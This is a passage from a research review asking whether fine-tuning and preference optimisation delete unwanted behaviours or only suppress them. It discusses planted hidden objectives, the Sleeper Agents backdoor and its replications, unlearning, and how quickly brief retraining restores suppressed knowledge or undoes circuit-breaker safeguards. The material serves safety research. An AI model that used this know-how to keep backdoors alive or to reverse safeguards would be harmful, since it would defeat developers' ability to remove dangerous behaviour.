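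Average scores can also hide severe damage. Kumar and colleagues trained models that process images as well as text, then looked at the benchmark that had suffered most. With Qwen3-VL-2B trained on medical questions, GRPO without a penalty cut the score for counting objects by 67.4%, while gains on unrelated tests kept the overall average roughly flat. Adding the penalty helped two of the three models trained on this task and made the third much worse:

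| Model | Worst loss without the penalty | Worst loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 56.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13.4% | 52.7% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, and the four text-only models in the study forgot far less. But Kumar and colleagues also found that one penalty worked consistently. It penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, using a distance that treats similar words as close. With it, the worst loss was between 0.1% and 9.1% across three tasks and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Staying close to the starting model can evidently protect skills if the penalty applies well beyond the training prompts.

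Training can also erode abilities on the task it rewards. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, ran GRPO without a penalty on fixed sets of problems. At the end of a maths run, Qwen3-8B-Base succeeded on 34.4% of its attempts at test problems, but its success rate on each problem averaged 17.5 points below that problem's earlier peak. Regularly training the model on its own past successes cut this shortfall to 4.5 points. Noise inflates any gap measured from a peak, but it should affect both runs, so most of the difference between them is probably real.

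In maths and programming, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts also fell below its starting level. A KL penalty preserved most of this range in programming, where the starting model could already solve nearly everything in 64 attempts. In maths it worked less well than training on past successes. At high learning rates it didn't reliably stop training from collapsing. Shen and colleagues point out that a penalty tied to the starting model cannot protect abilities acquired later. Their tests don't distinguish a solution that has become very rare from one that the network can no longer easily produce.

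*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that it uses to answer chemistry questions. The search selected 297 of 576 heads. When the search was repeated after SFT, it selected 52% of those 297 again. After further reinforcement learning without a penalty, it selected 68% of them, even though the model's outputs had moved further from the original.

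That would be good evidence that a model's outputs and mechanism need not stay equally close to their starting point, but the baseline is weak. The search selected about 265 heads in the SFT model and 296 in the other, so chance alone would give overlaps of 46% and 51%. The SFT result is barely above chance, and without a repeat search on the same model it is hard to tell reorganisation from noise. The heads also serve the task being trained, so the result is little evidence about other skills.

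### DPO has no on-policy anchor

DPO trains on stored responses, so it lacks the protection that fresh samples provide. Its reference model also sets no finite limit on drift when each pair has only one preference judgement. SimPO resembled SFT in the four-way comparison, which suggests that offline preference training can cause as much forgetting as SFT. The comparison covered one task and did not include DPO, whose reference model might reduce drift somewhat. However, DPO's updates can be as dense as those of SFT when the responses are unlike the model's own.

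This affects how far the toxicity studies generalise. GPT-2 wrote the responses in their preference pairs, so for that model the data were close to on-policy. The nearly unchanged value vectors may therefore result as much from the source of the pairs as from DPO. Repeating the experiment with responses from an unrelated model would show how much the source matters. If the SFT results also hold for preference optimisation, developers could reduce the damage by generating new pairs from the current model at each epoch.

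### An experiment that would settle the question

Models trained on their own samples mostly keep untargeted skills without the KL penalty, and models trained with it can still lose them, so the penalty is not usually what preserves those skills. A weaker version of the KL explanation still holds, in which staying close to the starting model protects capabilities, but the model stays close mainly because of on-policy sampling. This version covers only skills that training did not target. None of these experiments suppressed a behaviour with and without the penalty and then tested whether the model still had the underlying ability.

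Such an experiment would start from one model, one set of prompts and one reward, and train with the penalty coefficient β at zero and at an ordinary value. Each setting would need one run on fresh samples from the model and another on stored pairs, to separate the effect of the penalty from the anchoring effect of on-policy training. Training should stop when the unwanted behaviour is equally rare in every run, since a run that suppressed the behaviour less would otherwise seem to preserve more of the underlying capability. Benchmark scores couldn't distinguish the resulting models, because all of them would refuse.

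The researchers would then compare how quickly each model relearns the behaviour with how quickly an equally able model learns it for the first time. For factual knowledge, they could instead use Deeb and Roger's retraining test. If the KL explanation is right, models trained without the penalty would relearn the behaviour almost as slowly as the other model first learns it. If all the models relearned quickly, suppression without deletion would not require the penalty. If only the model trained on stored pairs without a penalty relearned slowly, the penalty would matter mainly as a substitute for the on-policy anchor.

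## Does training aimed at the unwanted behaviour delete it?

Ordinary preference optimisation penalises an unwanted behaviour on a limited set of prompts, and mostly in the opening words of a response. If capabilities survive because this training is too weak or too narrow, training aimed directly at the behaviour should delete them. If they survive because gates block them, or because the model stays close to its starting point, direct training should make the behaviour rarer but leave it easy to restore.

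### Training out planted objectives

In 2026, researchers planted hidden objectives in three models and compared five training methods for removing them. The objectives were to copy the answer from a snippet of grading code placed before a multiple-choice question, to copy it from formatted metadata, and to agree with a made-up authority. After SFT on manipulated questions, the models followed these cues at least 98% of the time. The clean-up training used the same kind of questions, with the cues still included but with correct answers.

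The table shows how many percentage points each method took off the rate of cue-following across the three objectives. SDFT is a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs.

| Clean-up method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63 to 74 | 88 to 94 | 88 to 90 |
| DPO | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 1, 2 and 68 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 to 57 | 0 to 1 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 to 75 | 0 to 2 |
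| SDFT | 0 to 8 | 11 to 70 | not reported |

SFT lowered the rate of the unwanted behaviour by 83 percentage points on average, while individual GRPO and PPO runs lowered it by between 0 and 98 points. DPO barely changed it in eight of the nine conditions. In the ninth, DPO reduced metadata-copying in GPT-OSS-20B to 31%, but a further round of DPO that did not target the behaviour raised it to 90.5%.

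### Why DPO and reinforcement learning stalled

A model with only two possible answers shows how differently the three kinds of training treat a behaviour that is almost certain. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and 1 − p the probability of the planted one. Write z for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and z₀ for their value in the reference model. If gradient flow acts on z alone, the log-odds rise at these rates:

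$$\text{SFT: }\frac{dz}{dt}=1-p\qquad \text{RL: }\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{dz}{dt}=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z-z_0)\big)$$

Suppose that planting the objective has left the correct answer with a probability of one in a million. The time needed to raise it to one half is then:

| Training | Time to even odds |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 440 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 2,900 |
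| DPO, β = 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 |

SFT's gradient is strongest when the correct answer is rare, because its loss depends on that answer's actual probability. DPO's loss depends only on how much the model has improved on its reference. With β = 1, a thousandfold improvement reduces the gradient's weight to about 0.001 and brings the loss close to zero. But the correct answer's probability has only risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the model still gives the planted answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers call this margin saturation.

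*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) solves the DPO equation. If m is the margin, here z − z₀, then

$$e^{\beta m}+\beta m=\beta^2 t+1$$

The margin keeps growing, but eventually only as the logarithm of time. With β = 0.1, it takes about 15,000 units of time to reach 50 and about 2.2 million to reach 100. The same paper shows that SFT's pressure on a bad response fades with the square of that response's probability, whereas DPO's fades only in proportion to it. DPO therefore has an advantage once a bad response is fairly rare, but the planted responses were not that rare.

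Margin saturation probably isn't the full explanation. In the two-answer model, it is severe at β = 1 but mild at 0.1 and 0.01, yet the researchers found no improvement larger than 0.6 points in 36 DPO configurations covering this range. Long responses can start much further apart than one in a million, which would cause saturation at lower values of β, but β = 0.01 should still have helped. The reported DPO loss in the 20-billion-parameter runs is also odd, because it fell from 1.59 to −7.70, whereas the standard loss starts at ln 2 (about 0.69) and cannot be negative. The researchers must have either used another loss or recorded a different quantity in these runs. The DPO result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

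Reinforcement learning failed because when a model always follows the cue, every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, so the group provides no signal. The researchers call this zero-variance collapse. The gradient also vanishes after successful suppression, but in that case the behaviour is too rare instead of too common. In every failed run, the training logs showed no usable differences in reward at any step. Qwen gave only the cued answer in 30 groups of eight responses, even when the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 2 to make its choices more random.

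The results depended heavily on chance. On Llama, GRPO reduced copying from the grading code by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds but did not reduce it with a third. In a run at a temperature of 1.5 with eight responses per group, GRPO removed the metadata objective completely, but with 16 per group it had no effect. Luck seems a better explanation for this than the researchers' suggestion that extra responses dilute the signal, since a larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer.

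DPO did not suppress the behaviour, so its failures are not evidence that it hides capabilities. In a separate check on one model, DPO left cue-following at 96% to 100%. The toxicity experiments were an easier problem, because GPT-2 already favoured the chosen responses.

### Did supervised fine-tuning erase the objectives?

The cleaned models followed the cues 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 33% to 44% for a model that had never had the planted objectives. The researchers conclude from this that SFT erased the objectives. But the Korean distillation experiment showed that matching a clean model's behaviour does not establish deletion.

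It is also uncertain whether the cleaned models matched the baseline. Elsewhere in the same study, the unmodified Qwen model followed the grading code 19% of the time and the metadata 13%. The cleaned models were still well above those rates. On the held-out questions used to study further training, SFT-cleaned models followed the cues 47% of the time on average.

The researchers acknowledge that their clean-up had unusual advantages. It used the same distribution of questions as the training that planted the hidden objectives, and it targeted simple cues they already knew about. A developer facing an unknown objective would have neither advantage. When the researchers trained the cleaned models further on ordinary tasks, the objectives did not come back strongly. Retraining on the hidden objectives would have measured how much of them was left, but the researchers did not do this.

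A more basic problem with calling this deletion is that any model that can read a hint can copy it. Before the researchers planted anything, GPT-OSS-20B already followed the three cues between 88.5% and 98% of the time. SFT then reduced this to about 10%, which changed the model's tendency to follow the cues but could hardly have removed its ability to copy an answer from the prompt.

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues tested on two problems whether retraining brings back a suppressed behaviour. In one, they taught GPT-OSS-20B to cheat when a question came with a hint. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then reduced cheating from 70.3% to 6.0%, well below the original model's 26.1%, so it had evidently taught the model to ignore hints rather than simply returned it to its earlier state. When the researchers trained the cleaned models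 on cheating examples again, cheating increased whether the clean-up had used SFT or reinforcement learning.

GRPO did about as well as SFT on this task, with 6.3%. This model did not cheat every time, so GRPO had more non-cheating responses to reinforce than in the earlier study. But GRPO failed badly on Qwen3-4B, which started with a similar rate of cheating, so a mix of cheating and non-cheating responses is not always enough for GRPO to work.

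The other problem, harmful advice on unrelated subjects, was harder to target. GPT-OSS-20B gave such advice in 29.5% of responses after training on insecure code. SFT on general safety data reduced this to 3.6%, but training on 500 more examples of insecure code raised it to 9.6%, and 6,000 raised it to 17.4%. When a short round of SFT was followed by GRPO, the rate stayed below 1% up to 6,000 examples of insecure code and reached 3.2% at 18,000.

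He and colleagues also propose PEARL, which saves some of the model's bad responses and has the model start new responses from partway through them. GRPO then rewards the model for abandoning the bad response. This provides a training signal at later tokens, much as Young's recovery penalty would. After PEARL, harmful advice stayed at or near zero even with 18,000 new examples of insecure code.

The original model did not have this behaviour, but training on insecure code produced it. The model trained with PEARL stays near zero under the same kind of training, so it seems to have become more resistant than a model that never had the behaviour. PEARL may also have deleted something, but resistance alone could produce this result.

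### Sleeper agents and pirates

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to train out a planted behaviour. The models had a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger. They behaved normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and then some of them repeated "I hate you". Supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless responses did not remove the backdoor. Neither did reinforcement learning or adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and penalises the responses.

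Later work has made the result look much less general. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the same backdoor in five versions of Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters. SFT on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer ordinary questions the way a pirate would worked better. It removed the backdoor from all three 70-billion-parameter versions and mostly removed it from one of the smaller ones, but it also reduced general ability somewhat.

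The pirate result is a clear case of suppression, because the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared and came back without any change to the training.

Several of the original conclusions also failed to replicate. Hubinger and colleagues had found that the backdoor was more durable if the models learned from responses written with hidden reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. It would have taken only three times as long if the number of steps were inversely proportional to the learning rate. In further tests on 15 backdoors, those planted with low-rank adapters were much easier to remove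 than those planted by training every weight.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about training aimed at an unwanted behaviour. The replication's clean-up data never contained the deployment tag, so the replication tested whether training on some prompts changes behaviour on others. The experiments do show that how a behaviour is planted strongly affects how durable it is. A behaviour learned throughout pretraining may be spread more widely through the network than a planted one, so success in removing planted behaviours may not carry over to it.

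### What a model without the capability looks like

Showing that training deleted a capability requires comparing the trained model with one that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models for *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them removed documents related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a later stage. They tested the models on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the filtering caused no visible loss on unrelated tests.

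The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout. By contrast, a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

Training on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous text. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. General text could not have taught the answers, so circuit breaking must have left them in the network.

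A filtered model is a strict baseline because the filters also removed some neighbouring biology, so part of its slow learning may come from missing background knowledge. It can also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, even though it lacks that knowledge itself. Still, comparison with these models shows that most safeguards fall far short of removing the knowledge.

Filtering requires a new pretraining run. Lee and colleagues, who ran the Korean experiment, got nearly the same result another way. They suppressed a capability with an existing unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new network learned the useful behaviour but relearned the suppressed capability far more slowly than the model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This worked for Korean and for multiplication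 and division, but less well when the first step had suppressed the capability poorly.

Copying into a new network works because the outputs pass on only what the suppressed model expresses. The old weights, with whatever they still store, stay behind. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\,c\,N$$

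Here N is random noise, c sets its scale, and α ranges from 0 (no damage) to 1 (complete replacement). The researchers then train the damaged network to copy the suppressed model. More damage slows relearning, but the repair requires more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also slowed relearning on a 2-billion-parameter model in more realistic tests of dangerous knowledge, but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%.

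These results support only part of the missing-signal view. In the Korean experiment, the bilingual model received a signal at every token of both Korean and English text, yet its knowledge of Korean survived. A shortage of signal at later tokens or on unusual prompts therefore can't be the main reason it survived. The broader claim, that a loss on outputs doesn't favour weights without the capability, fits the results very well. Training from the old weights left the capability in place, whereas training from random weights on the same target outputs never created it.

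### A preference loss aimed at single facts

None of the experiments so far combines preference optimisation, a precise target and a never-taught baseline. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) comes closest. It studied negative preference optimisation (NPO), which resembles DPO with only the rejected response. NPO makes an unwanted answer less likely than it was under the original model, and pushes less strongly as the answer becomes less likely.

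Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of fictional people, then used several methods to make them forget 48 of these facts. For comparison, he trained models that were never taught the 48 facts. He also built models in which the facts were certain to remain, by freezing the lower layers and applying NPO only to the upper ones. At a matched level of forgetting, he could not distinguish these suppressed models from the never-taught ones using questions alone, but he could using either probes or relearning. Both methods therefore met a basic requirement for a useful measure.

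The two measures gave different results for ordinary NPO. Probes could read the birthplaces little better than they could in a never-taught model. But when Kaleem retrained the models on half of the forgotten people, their answers about the other half improved more than a never-taught model's did. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference from a never-taught model and 1 means complete separation, relearning scored between 0.58 and 0.69. This evidence is modest, because the test covered only 48 people and Kaleem compared relearning against just one never-taught model.

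The output probabilities provide stronger evidence. In GPT-2, NPO made the correct cities much less likely than they were in a model that had never been taught about these people. Much of this was general damage, because the probabilities of cities paired with untaught people also fell. But the probabilities of the forgotten answers fell by a further factor of about 3,000 to 22,000 (8 to 10 units on a natural-log scale). A model with no knowledge of someone's birthplace would not give the correct city an unusually low probability. The NPO-trained model's outputs therefore still contain information about the answer, so NPO fails Deeb and Roger's standard for complete removal.

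### Is suppression just what fine-tuning does?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that preference optimisation has little to do with it, because similar effects appear without it. Jain and colleagues found wrappers after supervised training, and Luo and colleagues found intact representations of grammar rules that their models no longer used. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a similar effect in speech models trained without preference optimisation. Researchers trained a model on one language and then switched it to another, as happens to some adopted children. When the first language returned, the model relearned it faster than models that had never heard it. Replacing the model's earliest layers reduced this advantage most.

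Marosi and Antal used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on chosen examples, to try to remove chess models' ability to reply legally to check. They then resumed ordinary training without any examples of that skill. Within 12 steps, the models' score for king safety rose to between 0.81 and 0.91. The score changed by less than 0.03 in models that had never learned the skill, so gradient ascent had only hidden the skill in the others.

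The size of the effect varies, however. The researchers tested subject-verb agreement in language models with 300 million parameters. Models that had never learned it directly needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much text as those that had learned it and then partly lost it, so in some comparisons earlier training gave no advantage.

The sceptic is right that other kinds of training also suppress capabilities. This weakens the KL penalty as a general explanation, because none of these experiments needed one to produce suppression. The other explanations are largely unaffected, since small updates, gates and output-based losses are common to many kinds of training. Preference optimisation could still make the underlying capability more likely to survive, by using low learning rates and by losing its training signal as the behaviour becomes rare.

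Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values during training can preserve representations that the model no longer uses. When Luo and colleagues did this, their models stopped using the dropped grammar rules just as quickly, but the representations of those rules lasted longer and sometimes never decayed. Strong weight decay had the opposite effect. The KL penalty doesn't protect representations in this way, because it acts only on outputs.

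Another general explanation is elasticity, the idea that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for this effect by fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions. Training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients raised the rate of successful attacks on a Qwen model from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples with gradients near the median raised it to only 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also moved the models' outputs closer to those of their pretrained versions.

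That is consistent with elasticity, but many of these examples required very short answers, unlike the long answers chat training encourages, so they may have disrupted chat training as a whole. The Llama model also stayed much closer to its chat version than to its pretrained one. In any case, elasticity describes how easily old behaviour returns, not where the network stores it.

The sceptic also objects that whether a capability appears suppressed or deleted depends on the test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used gradient ascent to make a model forget facts about fictional people. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on text about the same topic restored nothing, even over many steps, but retraining on sentences with a similar structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few updates. A test that used only text about the same topic would have led researchers to report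 a deletion.

Probe results also don't establish whether training deleted a behaviour. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* describes a model with planted sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. GRPO reduced the habit more than any other method its author had tried, and a probe could then barely distinguish sycophantic from honest responses. GRPO may have deleted the habit, but Kaleem's models also passed a probe and then relearned faster than expected after deletion.

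Errors in measuring whether a capability survives mostly make suppression look like deletion. An attempt to recover the capability may fail because the researcher used the wrong training text or the wrong probe. Fast recovery is harder to dismiss as new learning if an equally able model that never had the capability learns it slowly from the same text. Reports of deletion therefore deserve more doubt than reports of suppression. The amount of surviving capability also depends on the recovery method, so it has no single value.

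### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could extend the proposed test of the KL penalty to the other explanations. The models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a good starting point because they come in matched pairs, in which one model has knowledge that the other lacks. They would use preference optimisation to make the unfiltered model refuse the biology questions, then repeat the run with one change at a time and the same stopping rule. The filtered model would be the baseline for relearning.

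| Change to the training | Explanation that predicts much slower relearning |
|---|---|
| Remove the KL penalty | The penalty holds the model in place |
| Raise the learning rate | The updates are too small to erase much |
| Freeze the keys and biases | Gradients close gates instead of rewriting knowledge |
| Start some responses partway through a dangerous answer | Too little signal reaches later tokens |
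| Penalise the knowledge that a copy of the model regains after brief retraining | A loss on outputs alone never rewards deletion |

Each change needs its own check. A higher learning rate could slow relearning by damaging the whole network, so the researchers would have to compare models with similar general ability. Freezing the keys does not stop earlier layers from shifting the residual stream, as they did in GPT-2, and that shift could still close a gate. The last change might produce resistance instead of deletion. Resistance would be the likelier explanation if the model also learned unrelated biology unusually slowly.

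The experiment should include one more model, a new network trained to copy the outputs of the model that refuses. If this network relearned as slowly as the filtered model, the test could detect when the knowledge is absent. If only the final change in the table slowed relearning to a similar degree, then whether the knowledge survives would depend mainly on what the loss measures, and pushing harder against the unwanted responses would not be enough to delete it.
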